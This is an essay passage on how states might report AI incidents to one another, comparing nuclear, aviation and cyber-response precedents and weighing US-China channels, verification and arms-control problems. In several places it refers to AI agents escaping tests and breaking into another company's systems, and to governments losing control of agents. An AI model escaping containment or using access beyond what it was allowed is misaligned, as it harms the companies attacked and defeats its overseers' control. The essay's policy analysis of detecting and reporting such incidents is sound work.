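The nuclear convention was a response to the Chernobyl disaster. A reactor at the Soviet plant exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later workers at a Swedish power station detected radioactive contamination that had not come from their own plant. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening. States adopted the convention five months later. It requires a government to notify the countries that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, "forthwith". The government must give the nature, time and location of the accident, and provide further information as it becomes available.

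The convention's trigger for reporting has proved to be a weakness. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear complex. Russia denied being the source, and no state has reported the release. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to endanger health, so the convention probably did not require a report. California's law failed to cover the Hugging Face breach for a similar reason. Both rules depend mainly on harm, so they can miss an event that reveals a serious danger but causes too little harm to require a report.

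An AI convention could copy the short first notice. A government could tell others which kind of system an escaped agent attacked before it knows why the agent escaped. Such a notice would reveal little about a developer's methods, so every state could receive it. The existing convention also requires contact points available at all hours, which would be cheap to set up for AI.

AI accidents would be much harder for other states to detect than nuclear ones. Sweden measured radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident, but an AI accident that stays inside a company's network leaves nothing for a neighbouring country to measure. Governments also license every civilian power reactor and know where each one is, whereas many don't know which AI models a company is running internally. A state can't notify others of an accident it doesn't know about, so an international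 duty to notify would work only if companies also had a duty to report accidents to their own governments. The international duty would probably exclude military systems, since the nuclear convention leaves the reporting of weapons accidents voluntary.

### Aviation

Aviation has separate arrangements for accidents and for lesser problems. After an accident, the country where it happened must notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft. Those countries may send representatives to join the investigation. Its only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and the investigators do not assign blame.

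The case for reporting near misses comes from the crash of TWA Flight 514, which flew into a mountain while approaching an airport near Washington on 1 December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the United States began a national reporting system run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA receives confidential reports, removes the names and publishes the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

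AI developers today are in much the same position as airlines in 1974, because one may discover how its agents escape a test while another runs the same kind of test with the same weakness. A neutral body could collect these cases and remove the company's name, but there are so few frontier developers that readers would often guess which one it was. Developers could also keep complete logs, much as airliners carry flight recorders, and GovAI's recommendation on preserving data would require this.

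Aviation also suggests an answer to the dispute over liability. Protecting people who report near misses has not prevented lawsuits after crashes. American law keeps official investigators' reports out of suits for damages, but victims can still sue using other evidence. A safe harbour for AI developers could make a similar distinction, covering a prompt report of an escape that harmed nobody but not a break-in at another company.

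Other features of aviation accident reporting would transfer badly to AI. An airliner design stays in service for decades, so a lesson from one crash protects thousands of nearly identical aircraft. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach never went on sale, and OpenAI has since restricted access to it. Lessons about training and containment may outlast any one model, but investigators would have to establish that each time. A detailed account of how an agent broke out could also help a criminal or a rival developer, whereas an account of why an aircraft stalled is of little use to an enemy.

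Prompt warnings also do not guarantee a good response. American regulators issued an emergency order on the Boeing 737 MAX nine days after one crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, but a second crashed in Ethiopia the following March.

### Computer emergency teams

Computer security has the least formal system of the three. When the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, the response was fragmented. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) recounts that the United States then set up a coordination centre, but it never became a world authority. Instead, response teams multiplied in different countries and industries, and in 1990 FIRST gave them a way to exchange information.

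No treaty requires a team to share. FIRST maintains a standard set of coloured labels for how widely a recipient may share a message: red for named recipients only, amber for people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know, green for the wider security community, and clear for the public. An analyst can therefore send a warning in minutes without negotiating a new agreement.

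Komaitis wants the government institutes that test AI to develop in the same way, with expertise in many countries and common rules for exchanging evidence. The labels could carry over almost unchanged, and so could the mixed membership. Hugging Face was the first to understand the July attack, and a group made up only of governments would have excluded the company. Existing computer emergency teams could handle many AI incidents, since a victim has to fix the same vulnerabilities whether a person or an agent found them.

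But most of these teams warn one another about attacks by outsiders. In July the attacker belonged to a respected company that would normally receive such warnings. A developer in that position has to report on itself, and doing so may get it sued and show competitors what its models can do. Goodwill is therefore a less reliable basis for sharing warnings than it is with ordinary hacking. Independent teams also can't investigate an accident in a model they have no access to.

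Political conflict can also disrupt a technical network. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. Computers in those countries remained connected to computers elsewhere, so flaws found there could still have affected other countries. A network for AI incidents that included both American and Chinese teams would face similar pressure in a crisis, when each side would most need to know whether the other had lost control of an AI agent.

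## Whether the United States and China need a common venue

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so each government could learn more about frontier AI from the other than from any third state. Each also has the most reason to hide information from the other, because no third state could do as much with it. Whether they need a common venue depends partly on what they would tell each other there and on whether each would believe the other.

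### What each government wants

American policy rejects a world authority over AI but allows international contact. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The White House had complained in *America's AI Action Plan*, released two months earlier, that many international efforts favoured burdensome rules or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. Trump took a similar position at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while China's president, Xi Jinping, urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

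The American vote against the Scientific Panel fits this policy, and so does American membership of the Evaluation Network, which has no authority over its members.

China supports the UN as a venue and has also proposed one of its own. In July 2025 its government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that backed the UN's planned panel and dialogue. At the same time Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a summit in South Korea that autumn. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the global South, at a conference in Shanghai in 2026.

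Chinese scholars have welcomed the Scientific Panel. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) calls the Panel's report a common starting point for discussion and praises its attention to the global South. It also lists subjects that need more study, including export controls on chips and ways to verify what happened after an AI agent causes damage. The US and Chinese governments left chip controls out of their own AI talks, so China may value a UN body partly as a place to raise them.

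### The official talks

Official talks on AI between the United States and China lapsed after a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, and the two governments held none in 2025. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found the gap of more than two years remarkable given how fast AI was advancing. The Geneva meeting had not been promising. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

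*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model led officials to discuss an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, he and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue.

The talks took place in New York in September, alongside trade negotiations. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for AI incident alerts. Xi then made a state visit to Washington. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) records an agreement to establish an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange in November. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum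 on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The two governments described this agreement differently. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" in the dialogue's name. The Chinese ministry called it the AI Dialogue. The difference may only reflect a preference in wording, but the two governments also have yet to define an "incident".

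Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the promise once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only major operations. The second version is much narrower, since an army makes thousands of minor decisions for every major one.

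It is not clear whether officials also held the planned November exchange. The Chinese outlet Caixin still listed it as due that month when it published an article by Gilad Abiri on 24 November. Abiri argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi were to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The public accounts so far describe an exchange of views and proposals, followed by a promise about military decisions. None mentions either government sharing a test result or a figure for its computing power.

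Public statements about the incident channel also did not specify who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should follow an alert, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that a Chinese negotiator had explained that time was short in September and the two sides had left the specifics for November. In the same post, the account argues for agreed deadlines, a list of what each side must share, consequences for failing to report, and a voice for other countries.

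Each government would have trouble choosing the right people to send. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) points out that neither has an institution with both the skill to test models and authority over national security. An American tester might therefore end up talking to a Chinese diplomat, much as happened in Geneva.

### Coe and Vaynman's problem

Even if both governments solved these practical difficulties and sincerely wanted to reassure each other, they might still fail for the same reason that states seldom agree to limit weapons. Such agreements save both sides money and reduce the danger to them. But *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that often no level of monitoring can show that a state is keeping its promise without revealing so much that the state becomes easier to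 attack or outmanoeuvre.

Suppose, for illustration, that a state gains 10 if it successfully hides a forbidden programme and loses 30 if the other side finds out. The state will keep its promise only if the chance of discovery is above 25 per cent. If each inspection has a 10 per cent chance of finding a hidden programme, two inspections give a 19 per cent chance and three give 27 per cent, so the agreement needs three.

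Each inspection also exposes secrets unrelated to cheating. If that exposure does the inspected state 1 unit of harm each time, three inspections do 3 units. A state that values the agreement at only 2 units will refuse it, even if it never meant to cheat. If a better inspection method halved the exposure, the total harm would fall to 1.5 units and the state could accept.

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms competition between the world wars and the Cold War. In the clearest case, Iraq's government feared that UN inspections would help the United States attack it, and newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. The United States and the Soviet Union had more success limiting missile launchers, because satellites could count them without anyone entering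 a base.

AI is harder to monitor than missile launchers. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that agreements are least likely when outsiders can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when it is spread widely through the economy and the armed forces. Both are true of AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Two governments could therefore disagree about which is stronger, and each could enter a confrontation expecting to win.

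### What a declaration of computing power would reveal

If China declared how many advanced chips each of its large data centres holds, the information could be useful because outside estimates are so rough. For Huawei's site at Horinger, the top of Epoch AI's range is almost four times the bottom.

American officials would not simply accept China's figure for its computing power, and they would learn little from it alone. China might understate the figure to hide a military programme, or overstate it to suggest that export controls had failed and were no longer worth keeping.

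To check a declaration of chips, inspectors would have to enter the buildings that house them, count them and identify their types. They might also learn where the chips came from, which would be a risk for China. If many were foreign chips that had reached China despite American rules, the Commerce Department would learn which gap to close. A declaration that Chinese companies relied on rented computers abroad would have the same effect. AsiaOne reports that the department further restricted such rentals in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

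The United States would face the same problem if it shared test results. If it told China that an unreleased American model could not yet take over a power grid, a Chinese specialist would want to see the tasks, the model's attempts and how hard the testers had tried. The specialist would also learn something from those records about attacking power grids and about how close the model had come. American officials already suspect China of stealing AI technology. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

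Even honest behaviour can be ambiguous. Bessent noted in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips that the United States allows them to buy, as they tried to build their own. He thought China was "probably many years behind". Someone else could read the small number of orders as a sign that Chinese chips had become good enough for many purposes.

The talks can add to the suspicion. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value the dialogue because it offers insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible argument to make in Washington, but a Chinese official who read it would have good reason to share less in the talks.

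Some statements still have value. A state that lies about a huge building risks exposure because satellites might reveal the truth, but it can lie fairly safely about the software running inside. States could therefore start with facts that others can already partly check, and treat the rest as statements of intent. The Shenzhen promise belongs with the statements of intent, because nobody outside an army can see whether a human approved a strike or merely watched it happen.

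### Safety research that rivals could share

If better inspection methods would make agreements possible, the United States and China have a reason to develop them together. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined four areas of safety research and judged two potentially suitable for cooperation between rivals: ways to verify claims about AI, and shared protocols for safety work.

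| Risk | How joint safety research could cause it |
|---|---|
| AI becomes more capable everywhere | Some safety methods also improve performance, as happened when developers trained models on human feedback |
| The rival catches up | The less advanced partner gains more from shared knowledge or resources |
| Secrets leak | Tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons draw on sensitive security information |
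| A partner does deliberate harm | One side hides a back door in software that both will use |

Most of these risks are lower for research on verification. A method for proving that a data centre holds a certain number of chips does not make an AI model more capable, and an agreed procedure for reporting a test can leave out the test's dangerous questions. Both sides also need to trust a verification method, and they are more likely to if their own engineers helped design it. The last risk does apply, because a device that one country built and installed in the other's data centre would be well suited to spying.

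Rival states have cooperated on sensitive technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. In 1988 each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, in a joint experiment that helped them agree on how to verify limits on testing.

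The Open Skies Treaty addressed the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. It let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, but only with agreed sensors of limited resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft first or insist on supplying its own. An AI version might let a foreign evaluator ask a model one agreed question and receive only the answer. But a good design is not enough to keep states in a treaty. The United States left Open Skies in 2020, and Russia followed a year later.

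Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of cooperation in each area but did not study the benefits, and they did not claim to have found the best areas. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, so he has a stake in the subject. Still, cooperation between researchers is already common. American scientists write more AI safety papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country.

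### Small steps and unofficial meetings

Rivals who cannot agree on limits can still take steps to reduce misunderstandings, which diplomats call confidence-building measures. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other the planned date, launch area and target area of long-range missile launches at least 24 hours in advance. These notices revealed little about the missiles, but they prevented a test from looking like an attack.

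Similar measures could help with AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the record of a workshop OpenAI helped to organise, discusses crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models, marking of AI-generated content, joint exercises and shared tests. An equivalent of the missile notice would be a message before a large test of hacking agents, so that the other country would recognise an agent that escaped.

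An essay from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that the United States and China could each easily mistake an AI-related cyber incident for deliberate escalation. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese bank in July instead of Hugging Face, China would have faced four days of activity with no one admitting responsibility.

An incident channel would shorten that delay, but a government could abuse it by describing a deliberate attack as an accident. The recipient could tell the difference only by examining the agent's logs, which might reveal how the sender builds and tests its systems. Even a simple alert can therefore force the sender to choose between reassuring the recipient and keeping that information secret.

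Scientists can discuss such problems before governments are ready to. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, researchers including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao have issued joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines" for AI systems, which should not, for example, copy or improve themselves without human approval or help to build weapons of mass destruction. Two years later the governments were still trying to define a serious incident, and a list like this would be a reasonable place to start.

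Critics worry that unofficial meetings spread dangerous knowledge. A conversation about why a safeguard failed can teach a listener how to defeat it, and informal meetings have fewer controls than official ones. The listener may also report to a government, and organizers invite well-connected people partly for that reason. The risk depends largely on the agenda. Scientists can agree that no AI should help design a pathogen, and they need not discuss how one might do so. A joint workshop on testing for that ability would be much harder to keep safe. Published statements carry little risk because everyone can read them, but for the same reason neither side learns anything from them about the other's private models.

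### Where the two could exchange information

A bilateral channel is the only option both governments have accepted, and like most small groups, it can move faster and keep information secret more easily than a large one. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington research institute, told the Indian news site ThePrint that she expected limited results but considered shared monitoring of incidents an important starting point.

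The channel's main weakness is that it depends on the wider relationship. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the earlier AI talks as a way to steady overall relations, while the United States treated them as a specialised forum for managing risk. If so, China may also suspend AI talks to show displeasure.

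The best evidence for a bilateral channel would be a real alert that arrived within hours, contained information not yet in the news and received a useful reply. The evidence would be stronger if the channel kept working during a dispute over Taiwan or chips. If the first alerts only repeated what a company had already announced, the channel would have little value beyond diplomatic courtesy.

A UN forum has the advantage of existing even when the two governments aren't talking to each other. Chinese and American scientists already serve together on the Scientific Panel, and the findings they share also reach every other country. American opposition is an obstacle, but the policy Kratsios described is directed at control and governance, which leaves some room for a non-binding exchange of technical evidence. The Panel's remit is a firmer limit because it excludes military AI, on which the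 two leaders claimed progress in Shenzhen.

The United States could show that this route is open by sending technical officials to the UN dialogue in New York in May 2027. Both governments could also show it by adopting a definition from one of the Panel's reports. The strongest argument for keeping American and Chinese members together on the Panel would be if they continued to agree about new incidents after bilateral talks broke down. That argument would no longer hold if American scientists came under pressure to resign.

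Groups can also proceed without one of the two countries, as the Evaluation Network does without China and China's 28 partnerships do without the United States. Neither country can then block progress by refusing to take part. But such groups can't tell the US government what China's private models can do, or the Chinese government whether an American company has lost control of an agent. They also increase the risk of rival blocs.

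Two developments would favour this approach. Chinese evaluators might adopt the Network's published methods without joining it, perhaps through the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions set up in 2025 as a counterpart to the Western institutes. Outside estimates of private models might also prove accurate. Researchers could check these estimates whenever a developer later revealed when an internal model first reached a given score. If they were usually right to within a month or two, a common venue would matter less for judging a rival's progress.

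### Whether a crisis has to come first

States may share little information through any of these venues until something goes badly wrong. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore.

Some past agreements to share information followed a crisis or disaster. Washington and Moscow agreed to create their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Chernobyl accident led to the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. The events of 2026 suggest that a scare can be enough. The American administration had shown little interest in talks with China about an emergency channel, but it changed its mind within weeks, and officials from the two countries began to discuss one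 even though Mythos had caused no catastrophe.

A crisis can also drive rivals apart. Covid-19 killed millions of people and gave every government a reason to share information about diseases. The United States and China instead argued about where the virus had come from, and in 2020 Trump announced that the United States would leave the World Health Organization. Member states adopted an agreement on pandemics only in 2025, without the United States.

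The difference may lie in whether each side blames the other. Nobody doubted whose reactor had exploded at Chernobyl, but the origin of an AI attack may stay uncertain for days, as it did at Hugging Face. An AI crisis that began with an attack of unknown origin could easily resemble the pandemic more than the missile crisis. The two governments would then need to reach the right official at once and agree on which evidence to compare. This would be much easier if they had already staffed the channel and practised using it.
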